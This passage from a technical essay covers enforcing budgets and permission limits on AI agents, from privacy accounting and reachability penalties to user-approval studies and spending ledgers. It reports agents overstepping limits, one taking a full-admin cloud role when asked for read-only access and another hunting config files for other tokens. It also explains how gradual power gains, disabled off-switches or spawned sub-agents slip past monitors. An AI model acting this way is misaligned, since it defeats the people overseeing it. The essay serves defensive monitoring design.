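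But knowing the total doesn't help much if nobody knows the threshold. In Kagan's example of a fishing village, everybody could count the fish caught, but nobody knows at what number the fish population will collapse. Suppose the collapse is equally likely to come with any of the first twenty extra fish. The first has a 1 in 20 chance of causing it. If ten have done no harm, the next has a 1 in 10 chance, and if nineteen have done none, the twentieth is certain to cause it. The villagers may feel safer after each fish that does no damage, although the next one is more likely to cause the collapse.

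Even if a harm has no sharp cutoff, the company can set a sharp budget by choosing a figure low enough that nobody would call any total below it harmful. The budget then blocks some totals that might have been fine, but nobody has to decide which purchase does the damage.

### Privacy loss, where simple addition overstates

The totals so far have been correct but hard to relate to harm. With privacy, simple addition gives too high a total. Suppose the agent may ask a customer database statistical questions, such as how many customers complained this month. If the agent asks enough questions, exact answers could reveal details about individual customers, so the database adds random noise to each answer.

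*Differential privacy* is the standard way to measure what such answers can reveal. An answer has a privacy loss of at most ε if adding or removing one customer's record changes the probability of any possible answer by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so a single answer reveals very little about whether a given customer is in the database.

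For several questions the factors multiply, so their exponents add up. After 100 questions at 0.1 each, the total is 10 and the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This bound is always valid, but it assumes that all 100 answers point in the same direction. In 2010 Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved a bound, now called *advanced composition*, that allows for answers that partly cancel out. For k questions it is

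ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

where δ is a small probability with which the loss may exceed the bound. With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million, the first term is about 5.26 and the second about 1.05, so the total is about 6.3.

Each term has a simple explanation:

1. The loss from one answer is a random number between −ε and ε. It is negative when the answer happens to point away from the truth about the customer.
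2. On average it is at most ε(e^ε − 1), which is about 0.0105 here. Over 100 questions this adds up to at most 1.05.
3. Random deviations from the average grow only with the square root of k, like the random errors in estimates of harm. The first term is large enough to cover them except with probability δ.

Suppose the database answers a yes-or-no question about one customer truthfully with probability 52.5% and falsely otherwise, which corresponds to ε = 0.1. Over 100 answers, the loss reaches 10 only if all of them are true or all are false. The chance that all are true is about one in 10²⁸, and on average only about five more answers are true than false.

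| Questions at 0.1 each | Simple addition | Advanced composition, δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 |

For up to 34 questions, simple addition gives the lower figure, and the company can always use whichever is lower. With a privacy budget of 10, simple addition allows 100 questions and advanced composition allows 216. The agent may choose each question based on earlier answers, as long as the company fixes ε and the maximum number of questions in advance.

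An overstated total is safe because the true loss is smaller, but it makes the agent stop earlier than necessary. Even with the better formula, unlimited questions aren't safe, because the total keeps growing with every question. A loss of 6.3 still allows a factor of about 550, which is a weak guarantee.

A monitor needs hardly any more memory to use the better formula. If the company fixes a different ε for each question beforehand, the monitor adds up the squares of these values for the first term and the values of ε(e^ε − 1) for the second. It can then calculate the bound on the privacy loss from these two sums, even though the loss itself isn't a sum.

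### Items that are worth more together

Other totals are too low, which is more dangerous. Suppose one file lists the company's customers by number and name, and another lists health complaints by customer number. Leaking either file alone would do harm of 1, but leaking both would show who has which illness and do harm of 10. A monitor that counts 1 for each file gets a total of 2, so an agent with a budget of 5 could read both.

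Weights that depend on the state, as in the file-copying example, fix this. The monitor records which of the two files the agent has read. The first file read has a weight of 1 and the second has a weight of 9, whichever order the agent reads them in, so the total is correctly 10. With a budget of 5, the agent can read either file but not both.

The repair works for any number of files and any pattern of interaction. Let h(S) be the harm from a set S of files, with h = 0 for no files. When the agent reads a new file x, the monitor charges the harm that x adds:

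charge = h(S and x together) − h(S).

If the agent reads three files, the charges are h(first), then h(first two) − h(first), then h(all three) − h(first two). The middle terms cancel, so the sum is h(all three), and the same happens for longer sequences. The order changes the individual charges but not the total.

The monitor needs only one bit of memory per file to record what the agent has read, but somebody has to know h. If the harms of 50 files simply add, the company has to assess 50 numbers. If any two files may interact, it also has to assess 1,225 pairs, which takes about 20 hours at one assessment a minute. Groups of three add another 19,600 assessments, or more than 300 hours. If every combination may have its own effect, there are more than a quadrillion to assess, which would take about two billion years.

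State-dependent weights are therefore practical when the interactions follow a simple pattern. If each of the 50 files contains either names or complaints, and the company cares only whether the agent has seen both kinds, the monitor needs four states: neither, names, complaints and both. Access rights can interact in the same way, and the number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of rights.

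Interactions also make it harder to check a set of rules in advance. Suppose the company has assessed all 1,225 pairs and lets the agent read any ten files. The company may have to examine a large share of the roughly ten billion possible choices to find out whether any of them exceeds the budget. For larger numbers this becomes the *clique problem*, which is to find a group in which every pair is connected. No fast algorithm for it is known. Monitoring a single run is still easy, because each new file requires at most 49 additions.

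If the company can't assess the combinations, it can count each file as the most harm that file could add, whatever else the agent has read. The names and the complaints then count as 9 each. No combination can do more harm than the sum of these amounts, so keeping the sum within the budget keeps the harm within it too. But with a budget of 5, the agent can't read either file, even though each alone would do harm of only 1.

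## Resource acquisition and repeated permissions: what to count

A company that limits its agent's access can't assess every combination of files or access rights, so it has to count something simpler. The obvious choice is the number of permissions, but permissions can be counted in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same agent.

### Stocks and flows

A *stock* is what the agent holds at one moment, and a *flow* is what it uses or gains over a period. Money spent is a flow, because "$990" means little until somebody adds "this month" or "since the start". The machines the agent is renting and the access rights it holds are stocks. The two are connected:

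stock now = stock at the start + everything gained − everything given up.

A stock can also cause a flow. Ten machines at a monthly rent of $99 each cost the company $990 a month in total. A limit of ten machines caps the monthly bill but not the cumulative spending, which reaches $11,880 after a year.

Suppose the company sets three limits on the agent's access rights. The agent may hold at most four rights at any moment, and may receive at most six in total and at most three on any one day. Here is its log for three days.

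| Day | Events, in order | Granted that day | Granted so far | Most held at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 grants | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tuesday | 2 revocations, then 2 grants | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Wednesday | 1 revocation, then 1 grant | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The agent breaks the daily limit on Monday with the fourth grant and the lifetime limit on Wednesday with the seventh. It never breaks the limit on rights held, but it would have on Tuesday if the two grants had come before the two revocations, because it would then have held six rights at once.

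Each limit suits a different harm. An attacker who takes control of the agent can use only the rights it holds at that moment, so revoking rights reduces this danger. Revoking rights doesn't protect data the agent has already read, so a company worried about leaks should count every right the agent has ever received. The daily limit matters if a security officer has to review each new right. If nobody revokes rights and none expire, an agent with a limit on rights held reaches that limit and can't take on new work, and the company will be tempted to raise the limit.

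### Why a count of permissions misleads

One permission can allow far more than another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, from when it still asked users by default before running a command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. 5% of users had rules that allowed every command. Another 43% had rules that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, since a Python program can do almost anything. Each of these rules counts as one permission, and so does a rule that lets the agent list the files in a folder.

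Approvals of single commands can be just as broad. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run an installation script called setup.py, which looks routine, but whoever approves it allows any code that the script contains. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude instead chose a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account, which added one role to the count, just as a read-only role would have.

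Rights also persist after the task that needed them ends, so a count of this month's grants misses older ones that still apply. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares ways of asking for approval, warns that "always allow" options silently widen what the user trusts.

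Finally, an agent can use one access right to gain another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an agent whose login failed partway through a task began searching configuration files for other access tokens. An agent that finds a working token this way gains a right without asking for it, so a log of granted permissions won't include it.

The company could give each right a weight that reflects the damage it allows. This deals with differences in reach, but not with rights that lead to others. For those, the company can work out everything the agent could obtain:

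1. Start with the rights that the agent holds.
2. Add every right that it could get by using them, such as a database password in a file it can read.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass adds nothing.

With 50 rights in the system, this takes at most 50 passes. The table compares the three methods for four agents, assuming that the weights of all 50 rights add up to 200 and that the deployment files contain the password for the customer database.

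| The agent holds | Count | Weight of the rights held | Weight of everything within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| twelve rights to read public reports | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| the right to read the customer database | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| the right to read the deployment files | 1 | 2 | 22 |
| the right to grant rights to anyone | 1 | 10 | 200 |

The count ranks the harmless agent as the most dangerous. The weights correct this but miss the password and greatly underrate the right to grant rights. Only the last column gives a reasonable ranking, but it requires a complete map of which rights lead to which others, and a password left in an unexpected file won't be on that map. The count doesn't require a map, so it remains useful as a second limit.

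### Measuring what an agent could do

Researchers studying the side effects of AI agents have tried to measure changes in ability without listing rights or weights by hand. Their measures use Markov decision processes in which the agent receives rewards instead of costs.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

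reward − β × d(s, s′).

Here s is the current state, s′ is a *baseline* state, d measures how far the two differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A simple choice for d is how hard it is to get from s back to s′. But any irreversible action then receives the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred more.

Their alternative, *relative reachability*, considers all states instead of just the baseline. Let R(x, y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is 1 if the agent is already there and smaller the longer it takes. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. The measure is

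d(s, s′) = the average over all states y of max(R(s′, y) − R(s, y), 0).

Suppose the company's system has 200 possible states, and the agent can reach 100 of them. For simplicity, each state is either reachable or not. If the agent deletes an old backup and this makes ten states unreachable, the relative reachability measure is 10/200 = 0.05. If it deletes all data and makes 60 states unreachable, the measure is 0.3. If it obtains an administrator's credential that makes 40 more states reachable, the measure is zero, because the formula replaces every gain with zero and so does not detect acquired power.

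Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a measure that includes gains, called *attainable utility preservation*. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The penalty for an action is

the sum over all goals of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

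where ∅ means doing nothing. In Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, the penalty is then divided by the sum of all Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that it doesn't depend on the units.

For example, suppose the auxiliary goals are processing orders, running large calculations and sending newsletters, and the agent could achieve 10 on each. With the administrator's credential, it could achieve 14, 16 and 12. The changes of 4, 6 and 2 add up to 12, which is 0.4 of the original total of 30. With Turner's default weight of 0.67, the penalty for obtaining the credential is about 0.27. The reward for finishing the task is 1 in his experiments, so the agent takes the credential only if doing so raises the expected task reward by more than about 0.27.

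Turner penalises an agent for becoming more capable because people must be able to correct it. An agent that prevents its own shutdown can achieve more than one that is switched off, so a measure that counts only losses of capability would not penalise it for doing so. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains also discourages useful changes.

*Empowerment*, an older measure, is how much control an agent's actions give it over future states. Krakovna and colleagues note that empowerment can stay the same when the agent makes one state unreachable and another reachable. A count of permissions has the same fault, because it doesn't change when the agent swaps a minor permission for a dangerous one.

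### What each action is compared with

All these penalties depend on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds made of squares.

The first baseline is the state in which the agent started. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who will eat it. Eating the sushi is irreversible and takes the world further from its starting state, so agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt, and the customer went hungry.

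The second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. It solves the sushi problem, since the customer would have eaten anyway, but creates another. In a second world, a vase is about to fall off the belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Many versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt.

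The *stepwise* baseline avoids both problems. It compares each action with doing nothing from the current state, so each change counts once, when it happens. Agents with this baseline left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe.

After an agent has obtained 30 rights, doing nothing means keeping all 30, so the next comparison starts from there. Under this baseline, obtaining a 31st right therefore looks the same as obtaining the first, provided the two rights add the same ability.

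The comparison also has to look beyond the next moment. Putting a vase on the belt breaks nothing immediately, and by the time the vase falls, the fall is part of the baseline. Turner gives a related example with an off-switch. Let the only auxiliary goal pay 1 for each step on which the agent is running, with a discount factor of 0.996:

- If the agent disables the switch now, it can achieve 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250.
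- If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so it can achieve 0.996 × 250 = 249.

The penalty for escaping shutdown is then only 1, but it would be 250 if escaping were compared with actually being shut down. Similarly, picking up a password hardly changes an agent's measured ability if the agent could already read the file containing it. Both papers fix this by simulating what follows if the agent does nothing for several more steps after each alternative. In Turner's example, the agent is then still running in one simulation and switched off in the other.

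Doing nothing isn't always a sensible comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing causes a crash. Under that comparison, the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would spill in the crash too.

### Adding up the steps

Let V(t) be the agent's ability after step t, as a single number, and assume at first that it doesn't change while the agent does nothing. The stepwise change at step t is then V(t) − V(t − 1). Adding up the changes over n steps gives

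[V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(n) − V(n − 1)] = V(n) − V(0).

The intermediate values cancel, as they did in the charges for combinations of files, leaving the last value minus the first. Mathematicians call this a *telescoping sum*. Although each comparison leaves out earlier gains, the signed changes add up to the net gain since the start.

Absolute changes don't have this property. Their sum is at least as large as the net change, and the two are equal only if all the changes go in the same direction.

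| Sequence | Largest single change | Sum of signed changes | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| gain 1 at each of 100 steps | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| gain 100 in one step | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| gain 5 and give it up again, ten times | 5 | 0 | 100 |

A cap of 5 on each step blocks only the second sequence. The first passes, although the agent ends up with exactly as much ability as in the second and could continue for another million steps. A limit of 50 on the signed sum blocks the first two sequences, and the same limit on the absolute sum blocks all three.

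The signed and absolute sums correspond to stock and flow. In the log of access rights, the agent received seven rights and lost three. The signed sum is 4, the number of rights the agent holds at the end. The absolute sum is 10, the total number of changes. Counting only the increases gives 7, the number of rights ever granted. The company can limit the signed sum without storing any steps by comparing the agent's present ability with its ability at the start.

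If the agent's ability changes by itself, the signed sum equals the net gain minus the change that would have happened anyway. For instance, one of the agent's rights might expire every day unless the agent renews it. After 30 daily renewals, the agent holds no more rights than before, but each renewal was a gain of 1 compared with doing nothing, so the signed sum is 30.

Attainable utility preservation penalizes the absolute change in an agent's ability at every step, so the agent's total reward falls by β times the sum of these changes, apart from discounting and scaling. Gaining 100 units of ability in small amounts therefore brings the same total penalty as gaining them all at once, whereas a cap on each step would allow the gradual gain. Unlike a budget, the penalty doesn't limit the total, so an agent that gets more than β in reward from each unit will keep acquiring units. Also unlike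 a budget, it applies to losses, so an agent that gives up a right it no longer needs is penalized a second time.

Two details of the formula weaken the penalty further. Discounting makes later penalties smaller, but with a factor of 0.996 the effect over 100 steps is small, and 100 gains of 1 still add up to a penalty of about 83. Scaling matters more because Turner divides each change by the agent's current ability, so the same gain is penalized less the more capable the agent already is. The penalty for a tenfold increase in one step is 9 times the weight. In ten steps of about 26% each, it is only 2.6 times the weight, and with ever smaller steps it approaches 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. An agent can therefore avoid about three quarters of the penalty by growing gradually. Dividing by a fixed number, such as the agent's ability at the start, would remove this advantage.

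### Five small worlds and later work

Turner tested the method in five gridworlds, with 30 random auxiliary goals and several variants that each changed one design choice.

| World | Behaviour to avoid | Versions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | pushing a crate into a corner for good | no penalty |
| Damage | bumping into a person who is walking past | no penalty |
| Correction | disabling the off-switch | no penalty; starting state as baseline; penalty for losses only; no simulation of later steps |
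| Offset | rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt | "never acted" as baseline |
| Interference | stopping a pallet on its way to a person | starting state as baseline |

The full method, with the stepwise baseline, absolute changes and simulated later steps, succeeded in all five worlds. Even five random goals were enough to make the agent cautious, which suggests that the abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together. None of the worlds contained anything the agent could collect little by little, so the experiments didn't test gradual acquisition.

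The worlds were also tiny. Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which is impractical in much larger worlds. Attainable utility requires only one value function per auxiliary goal. The later chapters of Turner's thesis apply it to more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. There it reduced side effects without making the agent worse at its task.

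Turner proved that in a broad range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that seek power by keeping the agent's options open and avoiding shutdown. He later extended the result to many non-optimal decision procedures. These theorems concern most possible goals, so they don't show what goals a particular trained agent has. But they give a reason to measure ability as well as intended harm, since an agent could gain from extra access whatever its goal.

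Current coding agents, as publicly described, rely on simpler tools. In Claude Code's *auto mode*, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, fixed rules allow some actions and a second AI model judges the rest. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions, but Anthropic doesn't describe any running measure of what the agent has become able to do. In an early test, this model missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Often it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent.

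### How people respond to repeated requests

The traditional alternative is to ask a person each time. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests according to Anthropic's first post on auto mode, and 97% according to the one from August 2026. At 97%, an agent that asks for 20 permissions one at a time receives more than 19 of them on average.

Most permission requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one ordinary request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects,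 and Anthropic published the results to support its own feature. But neither point easily explains why refusals became rarer as sessions got longer.

Programmers' own accounts fit this result. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 programmers and surveyed 115 more. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all looked similar. Requests also look similar when an agent collects rights in small steps. Experienced users choose to receive fewer requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of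 sessions, and more experienced users gave it more freedom.

Code review, where people check an agent's proposed changes before these enter a project, provides longer-term evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, and the data don't directly measure its quality. Reviewing code also takes more time and deliberation than answering a permission request.

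Fatigue is only part of the problem, because a request usually describes only the next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine.

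The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about such requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four versions.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| the details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
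| the same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The improvement from the log version to the combined-effect version may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, these two versions did equally badly, with 7 of 30 unsafe requests approved in each.

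### One request or many

These results support asking once for a limited set of permissions. Instead of making twelve requests over a week, the agent would ask on Monday for twelve named permissions, with a spending limit of $600 and an end date of Friday. The person sees the total before granting anything and has to concentrate only once. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of those users presumably just wanted a different plan, but they had evidently read the one they rejected.

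In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81.3% were more likely to grant access when its scope was clearly bounded. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they normally choose "Always Allow" just to make requests go away. The system tested in that study limited each "Always Allow" choice to a specific boundary, while the ordinary version gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool. A program can enforce such boundaries without asking anyone. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) point out that whether an action stays within a budget has a definite answer, while whether it matches the user's intention can only be estimated. They also warn that asking too often trains people to approve without reading.

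One argument for separate requests is that the company can see what the agent did with its first seven rights before deciding on the eighth. If the agent asks for all twelve on Monday, nobody has that information, and the agent can't predict exactly what it will need, so it has an incentive to ask for too much. A person who faces a bundle of twelve may also accept two doubtful rights to avoid delaying the other ten. Some people want to decide each time, and 22.4% of those surveyed by Salerno and colleagues refuse blanket permission.

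The best evidence for this side comes from an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. Some participants approved or blocked each action separately. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. The first group blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions, and the second blocked 39.6%.

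The rules themselves directly allowed few of the excessive actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. When asked about an excessive action, participants with rules approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for those who decided on every action themselves. People may check less carefully when they believe their rules protect them, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

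Yan's result is stronger evidence against broad standing rules than against bundles. A rule that allows spending has no maximum, no list of items and no end date. The sessions were also too short to show the decline Anthropic observed after 50 requests, so they show separate approval at its best. For a handful of requests, asking each time is probably safer, particularly if each request lists what the agent already holds. With hundreds of requests, people will stop reading them, so a bundle is better for routine rights. The company can still require a separate request for anything outside the bundle and for rights that give access to many others, such as the right to grant rights.

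Bundles of permissions can also accumulate, even when each bundle looks reasonable. An agent that receives twelve new permissions every Monday will hold 624 after a year if none expires, but never more than twelve if each bundle expires on Friday.

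## Enforcing budgets on AI agents

Once a company has chosen what to count, a program has to keep the count and refuse actions that would exceed the budget. Many agents run without such a program. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogued 63 confirmed budget overruns from 2023 to 2026, in 21 frameworks for building agents. One cause is a retry loop, in which each failed attempt costs a few cents but the total can reach thousands of dollars before anybody notices.

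Khan looked for failures in public fault reports on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so the catalogue can't show how common overruns are. It does show that they recur in software that different teams built independently. Two people who classified the reports separately agreed closely on which ones described confirmed incidents (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but only moderately on the causes (0.44), so any count of overruns by cause is rough.

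### The admission rule

To prevent overspending, a ledger has to decide before each action. It needs three numbers besides the budget B:

- C, the charges so far
- R, the *reservations*, which are amounts set aside for actions that have started but whose final cost isn't known yet
- u, an upper bound on the cost of the proposed action

The ledger allows the action only if

C + R + u ≤ B,

and in the same step it adds u to R. When the action has finished, the ledger *settles* it by removing u from R and adding the actual cost to C.

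Suppose the company's agent has spent $700 of its $1,000, and one order for at most $150 is still in progress. The agent asks for a machine that costs at most $99. These amounts add up to $949, so the ledger allows the purchase and raises R to $249. A second request for $99 would bring the sum to $1,048, so the ledger refuses it. Then the first order settles at $60. C is now $760 and R is $99, so the agent can ask again and get the second machine.

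The rule keeps spending within the budget for a simple reason:

1. At the start, C + R is zero.
2. An admission raises C + R by u, but only if the result is at most B.
3. A settlement replaces u with an actual cost that is no larger, so C + R doesn't rise.
4. C + R is therefore never above B, and neither is C.

The same rule can limit a count or, as in CASEL's ledger, expected harm.

### When nobody knows the cost in advance

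For a machine with a fixed price, u is the price. Setting u is harder for a call to a language model, because providers charge by the *token*, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and nobody knows beforehand how long the answer will be. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a system that adds up usage after each call and stops the agent once the budget is gone, so it can't prevent the call that crosses the limit. In one test, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system stopped it.

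An agent can overshoot its budget if the system checks only that the amount spent so far, C, is below the budget, B. If each call costs at most m, the total can reach any amount below B + m. With k calls in progress at once, it can reach any amount below B + km. For example, with a $1,000 budget and 20 calls at a time costing up to $50 each, the total can reach almost $2,000.

Charging an action to the budget after it runs is still much better than not charging it at all. Ye and Tan recount an incident from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Even a late check would have stopped them soon after they passed their budget.

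Ye and Tan also tested their system on 70 programming problems. Agents with a budget used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem, compared with 34,606 for agents without one. They solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%, a difference that may be due to chance. The 50,000-token limit can't have caused the reduction in tokens, because the reported variance is too small for any of the 70 runs to have come near it. The reduction must have come from allowing the agents fewer rounds and calls and letting them see what they had left.

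Agent libOS (Zhang, 2026), a software layer between agents and the outside services they use, uses reservations instead. Before it sends a request, it reserves the largest amount that the request may use, and what it does with the reservation afterward depends on the outcome.

| Outcome | Treatment of the reservation |
|---|---|
| The action finished, and its usage is known | charge the actual usage and release the rest |
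| The action certainly never started | release everything |
| The action may have happened, but no result came back | charge the maximum unless a better measurement exists |

The last row matters when a program crashes or a connection fails. If an agent orders a machine and receives no reply, the provider may still have delivered it, and an agent that orders again may pay twice. Agent libOS therefore never repeats such a request automatically. Zhang's counters cover calls, tokens, computing time and similar quantities but not money, so a company would have to add prices.

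Reserving the maximum ties up part of the budget. Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost of a call. An adaptive estimate reduced this to 2.11 times for the median call. Working out the number of tokens beforehand brought the ratio close to 1 but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

A high cost estimate ties up more of the budget when many calls run at once. Suppose each call costs $1 and reserves $5. If the calls run one after another, each settlement returns $4, so the agent can spend $996 of its $1,000 before the ledger refuses a call. If the agent starts 200 calls at once, they reserve the whole budget, although they will cost only $200.

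An estimate that is too low is worse, because it breaks step 3 of the proof. According to Khan, estimates can be too low for models that write hidden reasoning before they answer. Providers bill for the reasoning, but the usual limit on answer length doesn't cover it, so for these models the company also needs the provider's controls on reasoning.

### Five agents and one balance

The ledger has to check the budget and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise, five sub-agents sharing a $1,000 budget could all read the balance at the same moment and see that $900 has been spent. If each wants to spend $80, each calculates a new total of $980, which is within the budget, and goes ahead. Together they spend $400, which brings the total to $1,300.

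The ledger may not show the overspending. If each sub-agent writes down the new total it calculated, the ledger shows $980 spent and $20 still available. Programmers call this a *race* because the result depends on which program acts first. In general, if k agents read the same remaining amount r and each spends all of it, the total exceeds the budget by (k − 1) × r. With $100 left in a $1,000 budget, five agents could bring the total to $1,400.

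With a combined check and reservation, the same five requests turn out differently.

| Request | C + R before | C + R + $80 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | $900 | $980 | allow |
| second | $980 | $1,060 | refuse |
| third to fifth | $980 | $1,060 | refuse |

The usual way to combine the two steps is a *lock*, which makes every other request wait while the ledger handles one. Khan found this race in 11 incidents in the catalogue and reproduced it in an experiment. A counter without a lock exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, while three alternatives, including a counter with a lock, never exceeded it.

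Programmers can forget the lock, so Khan also built a budget tool in the programming language Rust. Rust's compiler can reject code before it runs if the code copies a budget or keeps using it after handing it to a sub-agent. In the experiment, the tool limited spending no better than a correct lock, but it prevents the faulty version from running. Few teams could adopt it today, since Khan found no Rust among the 21 frameworks.

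### Budgets for sub-agents

Dividing the money beforehand avoids the race, because the sub-agents never read a shared balance. If the main agent gives each of its five sub-agents $200 and keeps nothing, though, one may run out while the others have money left. If four of them need $50 each and the fifth needs $300, the fifth has to stop at $200, although the company has spent only $400 of its $1,000.

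Ye and Tan reduce this waste by returning unused money to a shared pool when a sub-agent finishes, and by holding back 10% to 15% for unexpected costs. Their central rule, a *conservation law*, is that all agents together may use no more than the original budget. To follow it, the main agent must count what it hands out as already spent.

They tested this with three agents that researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics, and report no violations, meaning that the budgets given to the agents never added up to more than the total of 100,000 tokens. But one agent in this experiment used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000. If the other two had used 60,000 between them, the total would have been 116,000. Dividing the budget correctly protects the total only if each agent stays within its share, which again requires reservations.

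The alternative is to let sub-agents draw on the main agent's budget directly. In Agent libOS, each charge counts against the agent that acts and every agent above it. Suppose the main agent has $1,000, its sub-agent has a limit of $300, and an agent below that has a limit of $200. If the lowest agent spends $99, all three ledgers record $99. If any of the three agents has too little left to cover a charge, the software refuses the action.

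Without this rule, agents could multiply their budget by creating more agents. An agent with a $1,000 budget could start ten copies with $1,000 each, giving them $10,000 in total. If each copy did the same, the next generation would have $100,000.

### Costs that continue after the agent stops

The admission rule needs a mechanism that can refuse an action. Schneider's main theorem describes what such mechanisms can achieve if they see only the steps of the current run and can do nothing except stop the program. They can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation has a bad prefix. The argument has three steps:

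1. The monitor sees one run at a time, so the rule must be a property of single sequences.
2. The program may end at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will repair it. A sequence that has broken the rule must still count as breaking it, however it continues.
3. The monitor can reject a run only after finitely many steps, so every forbidden run must break the rule at some definite point.

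"The total never exceeds $1,000" meets these conditions, but "the final total is at most $1,000" doesn't if refunds are possible. The monitor can enforce the second rule only by enforcing the first, which also blocks some harmless runs. Schneider points out that a monitor can always enforce a rule by enforcing a stricter one, even one that forbids everything. Several monitors used together enforce all their rules, so the company can require each purchase to pass a price limit, a token bucket and a budget.

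The converse of the theorem is false, because no monitor of this kind can enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody waits longer than a certain number of seconds for a resource. The rule has bad prefixes, so it is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it.

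Rent, like elapsed time, keeps adding up after a monitor stops the agent. Suppose the agent is renting ten machines at $1 an hour each, and the monitor stops it when the bill reaches $1,000 at 6 p.m. on Friday. If nobody turns the machines off until 8 a.m. on Monday, they cost another $620.

To prevent this, the monitor must be able to turn off machines, and it must reserve enough rent to last until its next chance to do so. It could reserve one day at a time, at $240 for all ten machines. Four days cost $960, and a fifth would exceed the budget, so the monitor turns the machines off after 96 hours. For a contract that nobody can cancel, such as the twelve-month lease, the monitor must reserve the full price before the agent signs.

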